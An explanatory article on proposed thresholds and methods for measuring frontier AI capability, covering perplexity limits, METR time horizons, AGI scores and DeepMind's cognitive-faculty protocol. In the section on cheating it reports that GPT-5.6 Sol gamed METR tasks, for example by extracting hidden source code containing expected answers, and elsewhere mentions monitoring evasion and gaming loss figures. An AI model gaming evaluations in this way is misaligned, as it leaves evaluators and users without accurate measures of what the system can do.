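OpenAI is now promoting a numerical threshold for the whole industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for comparing developers' models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise only after developers had shown that their safeguards were sufficient.

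A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. To score it, testers take text it has not seen and note the probability, p, that it gave to each token that actually followed. Over N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the model gave the right tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The logarithms are about −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08, so the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. This perplexity equals the average uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

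Pachocki reports each model's loss, which he calls log-perplexity. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists his figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to pass a limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

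*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that testers can calculate the measure automatically and that it has stayed useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. Unlike a computing threshold, it reflects gains from better algorithms. It is also available before a developer has turned the raw model into a product.

Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, but one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference if everyone used the same text.

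The proposal also lacks most of what a rule needs. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on a first proposal, but it will be accurate if nobody ever sets a numerical limit.

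### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it.

His main objection is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. (Epoch AI publishes a similar index.) The scores below are from 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and the losses from 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*

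| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

These examples come from a period when loss was an especially poor guide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing that almost all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from work done after pretraining, with GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scoring about the same. Pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit on loss would restrain developers more now than it would have then. Pachocki also listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of such a limit, and proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements".

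Kaplan also warned that companies could make a model's loss look worse while barely reducing what it can do. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives any token with a Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its perplexity is infinite even though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but might miss a subtle change in the training data or in how the model splits up text.

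Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models to pursue the wrong goals. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held, so capabilities could jump if someone then broke or relaxed it. They still favour the proposal because it would slow development for a while and give the industry a standard to improve.

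That is a good argument if the alternative is no limit at all, but it depends on competent auditors, which OpenAI's proposal does not yet provide.

### Easy to measure or close to the danger

The thresholds that are easiest to check tend to be furthest from the harm they are supposed to prevent.

| Trigger | What it measures | When the result is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU computing threshold | Operations used in training | Before training, as an estimate | Misses gains in efficiency |
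| Perplexity limit | Prediction of unseen text | After pretraining | Misses reinforcement learning; easy to game |
| Score on a capability index | Performance on many tests | After all training | Tests become obsolete; a high score need not mean danger |
| Laboratory weapons threshold | Help with causing a specific harm | After specialised tests | Relies on the developer's judgement |

Alongside loss, Kaplan would track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These relate more directly to the danger than text prediction does, but they are harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in a recent METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

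Secrecy makes outside checks even harder. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. If a legal duty depended on AI R&D acceleration, a company's lawyers would have many grounds to dispute whether it applied.

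One way to avoid the problem is to tie a rule to an event. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anyone with access to the company's records could check the dates. But the wait is the same whether the new model is modestly or dangerously more capable than the last.

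A better arrangement is to use a simple measure to decide which models need close testing, and then use the test results to decide what happens next. The EU's presumption works roughly like this, since a provider can contest it and the Commission can designate models that fall below the threshold. The threshold has to be low, because a model flagged unnecessarily only goes through some extra testing, while a model that is never flagged may get no outside scrutiny at all. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

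## Comparing a system with people: which people, which tools, how reliably

Unlike a computing threshold, *Levels of AGI* and most definitions of AGI depend on a comparison with people. The tester has to decide which people to compare the system with, what tools each side gets, and how often the system has to succeed. These choices can move the same system up or down by more than one tier.

### Which people

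Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, compare it with a broader group, a large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school (high school in the United States). They wanted to capture the full range of human ability, but also the knowledge people usually gain through adulthood and formal education.

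Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), use a well-educated adult as their standard. This is easy to picture, but "well-educated" could mean a good school-leaver or someone with a doctorate. Burnell and colleagues also object that existing AGI benchmarks, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

The strictest comparison is with the best expert in each field, which is roughly what level 5 of Levels of AGI requires. No individual could meet this standard, because the best chemist is not also the best translator. The standard is also hard to measure. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the top score in their sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. The top score depends on who takes part, and a larger sample will usually include someone better. They suggest checking instead whether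 a system reaches the 99th percentile on all ten mental faculties they list, and would still want further checks before drawing conclusions.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a system scores 70 on a test, and people's scores follow a bell curve in both groups:

| Comparison group | Mean score | Standard deviation | Percentile of a score of 70 | Score needed for the 90th percentile |
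|---|---|---|---|---|
| General sample | 60 | 15 | 75th | 79 |
| Skilled adults | 80 | 10 | 16th | 93 |

The system scores two-thirds of a standard deviation above the general mean and one standard deviation below the skilled mean. Under the cut-offs in Levels of AGI, it would be Competent compared with the general sample but well short of Competent compared with skilled adults. To match the median skilled adult, it would need a score of 80, which is higher than the scores of about 91 percent of the general sample.

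Skilled adults and a representative sample of people differ most on specialist work. Hardly anyone in a representative sample can read a chest X-ray, so a system with a beginner's grasp of radiology would outperform nearly all of them and still be dangerous in a hospital. For abilities that almost every adult has, such as remembering a list or following a conversation, the two groups are much the same. It therefore makes sense to compare a system with skilled adults on professional tasks and with the representative sample on basic abilities.

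Familiarity with the work matters as well as skill. METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI can complete, pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its test tasks. Most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they average about five years of relevant experience, but they start each task without knowing the project. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

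Employers usually compare a system with their own staff, who know the project, so a model could beat a skilled outsider and still fail this comparison. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capability index.

### Which tools

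Burnell and colleagues give practical reasons for testing a whole system instead of a bare model. They also point out that people are modular. The brain has several connected systems, and exams test the whole person without trying to exclude any of them.

Tools can change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a memory test on historical events. If the system can search the internet, the test measures how well it searches, not its memory. Examiners usually restrict the tools people can use for the same reason. Burnell and colleagues would decide which tools to allow test by test, but they insist that people get the same tools as the AI system.

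In the invented example, suppose a search tool raises the system's score from 70 to 84. Compared with skilled adults who don't have the tool, the system rises from the 16th percentile to the 66th, which moves it from below Competent to Competent. If the tester then gives those adults the tool and their mean rises from 80 to 88, with the same spread, the system drops to the 34th percentile, so most of its apparent gain came from having a tool the adults lacked.

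The software around the model is harder to equalise because people have no equivalent. It gives the model tools, passes results back and controls when the run ends. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that scores on one set of problems differed by 37 percentage points depending on the interface. A developer can also keep adjusting the setup to suit a particular test, and the result then partly measures the developer's effort.

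METR's procedure limits this problem. Its staff choose and adjust the setup on a small set of practice tasks, then measure performance on a separate, larger set. After moving its tests to different software and expanding the set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the results of 14 models. The figures changed somewhat but mostly stayed within the earlier margins of error, which suggests that such changes don't greatly affect the results.

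Testing models in one plain setup still helps researchers find out whether a new model is better than the last one, but a product's tier should be based on the setup that customers get.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A system that succeeds half the time is impressive in a demonstration but may be useless for bookkeeping. METR's time horizon combines reliability with task difficulty, which it measures by how long a task takes a person. The time horizon is the task length at which an AI agent succeeds with a given probability. It does not measure how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

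METR calculates it in five steps:

1. Collect more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can check.
2. Ask skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where reliable times are missing, METR uses estimates.
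3. Let the agent attempt each task six times, within a limit on time and on the amount of text it can process.
4. Fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
5. Find the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50 percent and 80 percent.

The curve can be written as:

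p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). At the time, OpenAI's o3 had a 50 percent horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's latest update (Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026) uses much longer tasks than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

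Huxiu gives GPT-6 Astra much shorter horizons, of 12 hours at 50 percent and 70 minutes at 80 percent. Huxiu probably confused it with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, for which Wikipedia's *METR* lists 11 hours 59 minutes and 1 hour 10 minutes. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, also gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

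### What the gap between 50 and 80 percent implies

Whichever model they belong to, the two figures are enough to work out the whole curve. At the 80 percent point, (t / h)^b must equal 1/4. Since 12 hours is about 10.3 times as long as 70 minutes, b is ln 4 / ln 10.3, or about 0.6. The curve then gives these chances of success:

| Time a person needs | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% |
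| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |
| 120 hours | 20% |

The agent's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. If it succeeds on half the tasks of a given length, it succeeds on about 80 percent of tasks a tenth as long and about 20 percent of tasks ten times as long. An agent like this could be worth trying on a week-long job if the result is easy to check, and still be too unreliable to leave alone with an hour's work. If a model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours had the same tenfold gap, its 80 percent horizon would be about four hours.

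Success also falls more slowly as tasks get longer than it would if the agent ran a constant risk of a fatal mistake. With a constant risk, an agent that succeeded on 80 percent of 70-minute tasks would reach 50 percent at about 3.6 hours, not 12, and would finish only about one 40-hour task in 2,000. One possible reason is that agents notice and repair some of their mistakes. Another is that an agent fails consistently at certain kinds of task, whatever their length.

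METR's results for GPT-5 support the second explanation. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's 50 percent horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again therefore helps less than the 50 percent figure suggests. Two attempts would produce at least one success 75 percent of the time if every task were a coin toss, but only 58 percent of the time if just the mixed third were.

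Extrapolating the curve much further gives implausible results, such as a 99 percent horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon for any model. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found a problem with METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. When Fithian dropped that assumption for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose fairly steadily for shorter and longer tasks. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Horizons are still useful for ranking models, but equal multiples do not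 always represent equal progress.

### Human times, cheating and tidy tasks

The human times behind the measure are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. METR's averages also leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including those attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single model's figure. But the trend could also be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler did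 not have the data to check this.

Cheating can matter even more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR calculated the 50 percent horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
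|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as failure is the right default when assigning a tier, because an employer who asked for working software would not accept cheating as a substitute. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so the lowest figure could understate its ability.

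Even an accurate horizon applies only to the kind of work METR tests. Most jobs involve working with other people and producing results that no program can score. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. The November update therefore added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

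The difference appears even larger in companies' own data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) examined the length of task AI can complete with 80 percent success in real work at OpenAI and Google. For comparable models, the estimated task length on METR's scale was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived those estimates from Epoch AI's capability index, so some of the difference may come from the conversion. Even so, a task length of a working week on METR's scale is weak evidence that a model can replace an employee for a week.

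### Consistency on easy questions

A system can also be unreliable at things that people find easy, and asking each question only once may not reveal this. Burnell and colleagues warn that generative AI can produce very different results when it repeats the same task, particularly a complex one with several steps.

Suppose two systems each answer 95 percent of 1,000 easy questions correctly on a single try. The first always fails the same 50 questions. The second has an independent 95 percent chance of being right on each try, whatever the question. If the tester asks every question five times and counts only those that a system gets right every time, the first still scores 95 percent, but the second drops to about 77 percent. If one correct answer in five tries is enough, the second scores almost 100 percent.

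Asking the second system each question five times and taking the majority answer would remove nearly all its mistakes, but would not help the first. Users of the first system need to know what the 50 questions have in common. If they all involve reading images, the system could still edit contracts but should not read gauges. Testers should report results for text and images separately, because a single average would hide the difference between them.

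People make careless mistakes too, so a tester needs their score under the same rule to decide whether a system's consistency is below the human level. Close variants of a question are a better test for both than exact repeats, because people remember their earlier answer and a model normally starts afresh.

### How the choices move a tier, and what to disclose

Without reporting any false numbers, a developer who wants a high rating can choose the comparison group, tools and reliability standard that favour the system, and a sceptic can choose ones that count against it.

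| Choice | Tends to raise the tier | Tends to lower the tier |
|---|---|---|
| People | General sample | Skilled adults, or the best expert in each field |
| Familiarity with the work | Newcomers | Experienced staff |
| Tools | Only the system has them | Both sides have them |
| Test setup | Tuned for the model | Standard for all models |
| Reliability | One success in several tries | Success on every try and variant |
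| Cheating | Counts as success | Counts as failure |
| Scoring | Automatic checks | Judgement by someone who would use the work |

How strict the comparison should be depends on the system's use and the capability level being defined. Requiring success on every try makes sense for a system that approves payments, but not for one that looks for mathematical proofs, because a computer can check each attempt and one success is enough. Comparing a system with the best expert in each field is right for superintelligence, but using that comparison for AGI would set a standard that no human meets.

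Anyone who publishes a rating should therefore disclose:

- how many people took the test, how the tester chose them, and their relevant skills and experience
- what instructions, tools and time limits the people and the system had
- the version of the model, the setup around it, and how many other setups the tester tried
- the number of attempts at each task, and whether the score is for one try, the best try or every try
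- how the tester looked for cheating and how it affected the score
- which human results are measurements and which are estimates, and what happened to failed human attempts
- the margin of error, and separate results for kinds of task on which the system does much worse

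## Scoring a system across human mental abilities

After choosing the people, the tools and the standard of reliability, a tester has to choose which abilities to test. Psychologists have been dividing human intelligence into parts for more than a century, and two groups of AI researchers have borrowed from their work. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues add up the scores for the parts into a single percentage, while the researchers at Google DeepMind keep them separate.

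### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

The theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which scores rise and fall together when many people take many different tests. If people who are good at continuing a series of shapes also tend to be good at continuing a series of numbers, both tests probably draw on a common ability. Researchers group the tests this way and then study how the groups relate to each other.

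The resulting map has three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as working out a rule from examples or linking two unrelated items in memory. The middle layer contains broad abilities, including reasoning, acquired knowledge, memory and processing speed. The top layer is general intelligence, or *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who do well in one broad ability to do well in the others.

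Nearly all the major IQ tests of the past few decades follow this theory. Some psychologists criticize it, but no other account of human intelligence has as much data behind it. All of that data comes from people, though, and machines' abilities may not group together in the same way.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts ten broad abilities from the theory and makes each worth a tenth of an "AGI score". A system that matches a well-educated adult on all ten scores 100 percent. Many of the tasks are easy for people.

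| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
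| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the flat pattern that does not fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
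| Speed | Copy out as much of a text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 did best in knowledge, language and mathematics, where there is a great deal of training data. Of the 43 points it missed, 22 were in the three memory abilities. It got full marks for the speed of its reading, writing and arithmetic, but its overall speed score was low because it got nothing on seven other speed tests, several of which involve images, sounds or moving a mouse.

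Only one of the ten points for reasoning is for adaptation, which Hendrycks and colleagues test with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player sorts cards without knowing the rule, hears only "right" or "wrong", and has to notice when the rule changes. GPT-5 scored zero on this test. A system that failed it and stored no new memories could still score 89 percent overall.

The score also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics in 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed an unreleased model's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but that model could not score higher than GPT-5 in mathematics. A ceiling is reasonable for a measure of human-level ability, but it makes the total useless for judging claims of superintelligence.

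Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system. Testers can replace a set of questions when it becomes dated, and passing one set is normally necessary but not sufficient. Two graders may reach different totals, a drawback that Hendrycks and colleagues accept. They leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

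The 57 percent score dates from October 2025 and does not measure the level of current AI. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues' website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra against many proposed tests, and noted that nobody had directly evaluated it on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. GPT-5 was already near the maximum score in knowledge, language and mathematics, so any large rise since then would have to come mainly from memory, perception and speed.

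### Scoring 90 percent without lasting memory

A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for storing memories would score 90 percent, even though it would retain nothing it learned from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues describe such a system as having a form of "amnesia", admit that the total score could mislead, and recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities with it.

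They also concede that equal weights are only one possible choice. If each of the three memory abilities counted for 20 percent and the other seven shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to 44 percent. Keeping equal weights but leaving out speed would raise it from 57 to 60 percent.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which developers use a system's strengths to cover for its weaknesses. They think these workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality. One example is putting an entire codebase into the context window because the model can't remember it from one day to the next. This is expensive and does not scale to work that builds on weeks of experience. Another is giving the model a search tool to make up for its unreliable recall of facts, which does not give it a memory of its own dealings with a user.

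That is a fair warning about workarounds that break down, but a workaround that holds up is hard to distinguish from the ability itself. The sample tasks for memory storage include summarising the end of a novel draft from the day before and formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. An assistant that saves notes could do both without changing its weights. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. The DeepMind researchers deliberately ignore how a system stores information and assess only how well it keeps track of it. A system's score could differ by up to ten points depending on which rule the grader follows, so anyone who publishes a score for a current product should state the rule.

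### Averages that penalise a weak ability

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects to Hendrycks and colleagues' use of a simple average, which lets an exceptional ability make up for a missing one. In people, the abilities depend on each other. Someone with poor working memory, for example, will struggle with long chains of reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point when they compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, a comparison that is hard to reconcile with taking an average.

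GPT-5's ten scores show how much the method matters. As proportions of full marks, they are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3.

- The arithmetic mean is their sum divided by ten: 5.7 / 10 = 0.57, or 57 percent.
- The geometric mean is the tenth root of their product. One score is zero, so the product and the mean are both 0.
- The minimum is the lowest score, which is 0.

All three are versions of the generalised mean:

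M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores, and p sets how far a strong ability can make up for a weak one. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it gives the minimum. When p is 0.5, the formula averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result. The square roots of GPT-5's scores add up to about 7.0, so their average is 0.70 and the generalised mean is 49 percent.

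Fourati does not choose a single value of p. The coherence-based measure is the average of M(p) over all values from −1 to 1:

coherence score = ½ × ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24 percent and GPT-4 scores 7 percent. Fourati starts from a total of 58 percent for GPT-5, while the ten scores in the table above give it about 23 percent on the same measure.

The result depends heavily on how the formula treats a score of zero. When p is 0 or below, a single zero makes the mean zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with 0.000001, which is why the paper's table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent. If a more lenient grader gave GPT-5 one percent of the marks for memory storage, its arithmetic mean would rise by a tenth of a point, but its coherence score would rise from about 23 to 36 percent. No grader can measure long-term memory precisely enough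 to justify such a difference.

Fourati offers some outside support for the lower figure. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles, two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 percent, both much closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark score depends on how hard the designers made the questions.

The measure is more useful for showing which improvement would help most. Fourati imagines a successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30 percent for memory storage. Its coherence score would be about 54 percent, although its arithmetic mean would rise by only three points. But this assumes that a missing ability holds the others back. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage and was still excellent at mathematics. Its mean of 57 percent therefore understates its ability for some kinds of work, and its coherence score of 24 percent overstates it for others, so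 a buyer learns more from the ten separate scores.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues drew on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science for their list of ten faculties. Eight are basic, and the last two combine several of the others.

| Faculty | Examples of what it includes |
|---|---|
| Perception | Recognising objects, speech and written words |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions, such as controlling a computer |
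| Attention | Staying focused, but noticing an unexpected change |
| Learning | Acquiring a skill through practice or by watching someone |
| Memory | Keeping facts, events and intentions; discarding what is out of date |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting an impulse, switching approach |
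| Problem solving | Finding solutions within a particular subject |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding appropriately |

The two lists overlap but treat some abilities differently. In this list, learning is one of the ten faculties, and knowledge is part of memory. Speed is not on the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues would instead measure it separately for every faculty.

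Their protocol has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one ability as far as possible, and the tasks should vary in difficulty and format. The questions should stay private, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms, and publish the ten percentages as a profile with a margin of error.

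Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system that scores below the human median on any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system that scores above the median on all ten can match at least half of the people sampled on each one, and should do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample on each one.

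The second profile is harder to match than it sounds, because few people are above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be. Human abilities are positively correlated, so the real figure is higher. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one in eleven. The other ten would each have what counts as a significant weakness under the first profile. A system could therefore fall below the median on one faculty and still be a better all-rounder than most people, and the size of the shortfall matters more than whether there is one.

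So far, this is a plan for measuring systems, and its example profiles are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests, especially for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. They say researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance at real work, and that anyone deploying a system should test it on the actual job as well.

### The Kaggle contest

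To fill the gaps, Google DeepMind ran a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. Burnell and colleagues announced in March 2026 that entrants would have a month to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition, with $200,000 in prizes. The judges chose the best tests, so the contest did not rate any AI system.

The results came out on 1 June, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. Commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that AI had evidently written another winning entry. If they were right, that would be embarrassing for the judges, but an AI-written test could still be good if it separates people and systems that have the ability it tests from those that don't.

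zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions. It uses simple games whose rules or goals change partway through. In one set, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake but that it had to finish what it had started, and it kept building.

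In the other set, two teams of three creatures fight, and the player has to discover which creature does best against which opponent. Qwen3-30B, a fairly small Chinese model, found an ideal match on its third turn, then spent about ten turns confirming that its other creatures were worse. By then the strengths had reversed, but it did not explore again. Five people who tried these games found them trivial.

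In these failures, both models had the information they needed but did not act on it, which is roughly what psychologists mean by a failure of executive function. But five testers are far from the large, representative sample that the DeepMind protocol requires, and failures by two small models do not show that the best models share the weakness.

zxsimon also considered a way to test metacognition without relying on what a model says about its own confidence. The tester offers a bet in which a right answer wins one dollar, a wrong answer loses four, and declining to answer costs nothing. A player who wants to make money should answer only if the chance of being right is above 80 percent, since that is where the expected gain and loss balance. The model's choices then reveal how confident it is, provided that it understands the bet and tries to win. Varying the payoffs would give a fuller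 picture.

*Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry in the metacognition track, shows why the second stage of the protocol matters. It tested seven models on 100 items each, in three separate runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.58 and Google's Gemma-3-27B came last with 0.30. These scores rank the models on the benchmark's own scale, but without human scores on the same items, nobody can tell whether 0.58 is above or below the median person's score.

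### Reliability on easy questions

A profile can still miss careless mistakes. For example, full marks for arithmetic on a single attempt would not show whether a system gets a simple sum right every time. Most benchmarks don't check this either, because they measure the hardest work a model can do, as Rojas notes in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (2026).

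*We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) introduces Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's attempt to measure reliability directly. Its 544 prompts test whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time. At the launch in November 2026, the company also offered $50,000 in prizes for finding tasks that leading models still fail.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

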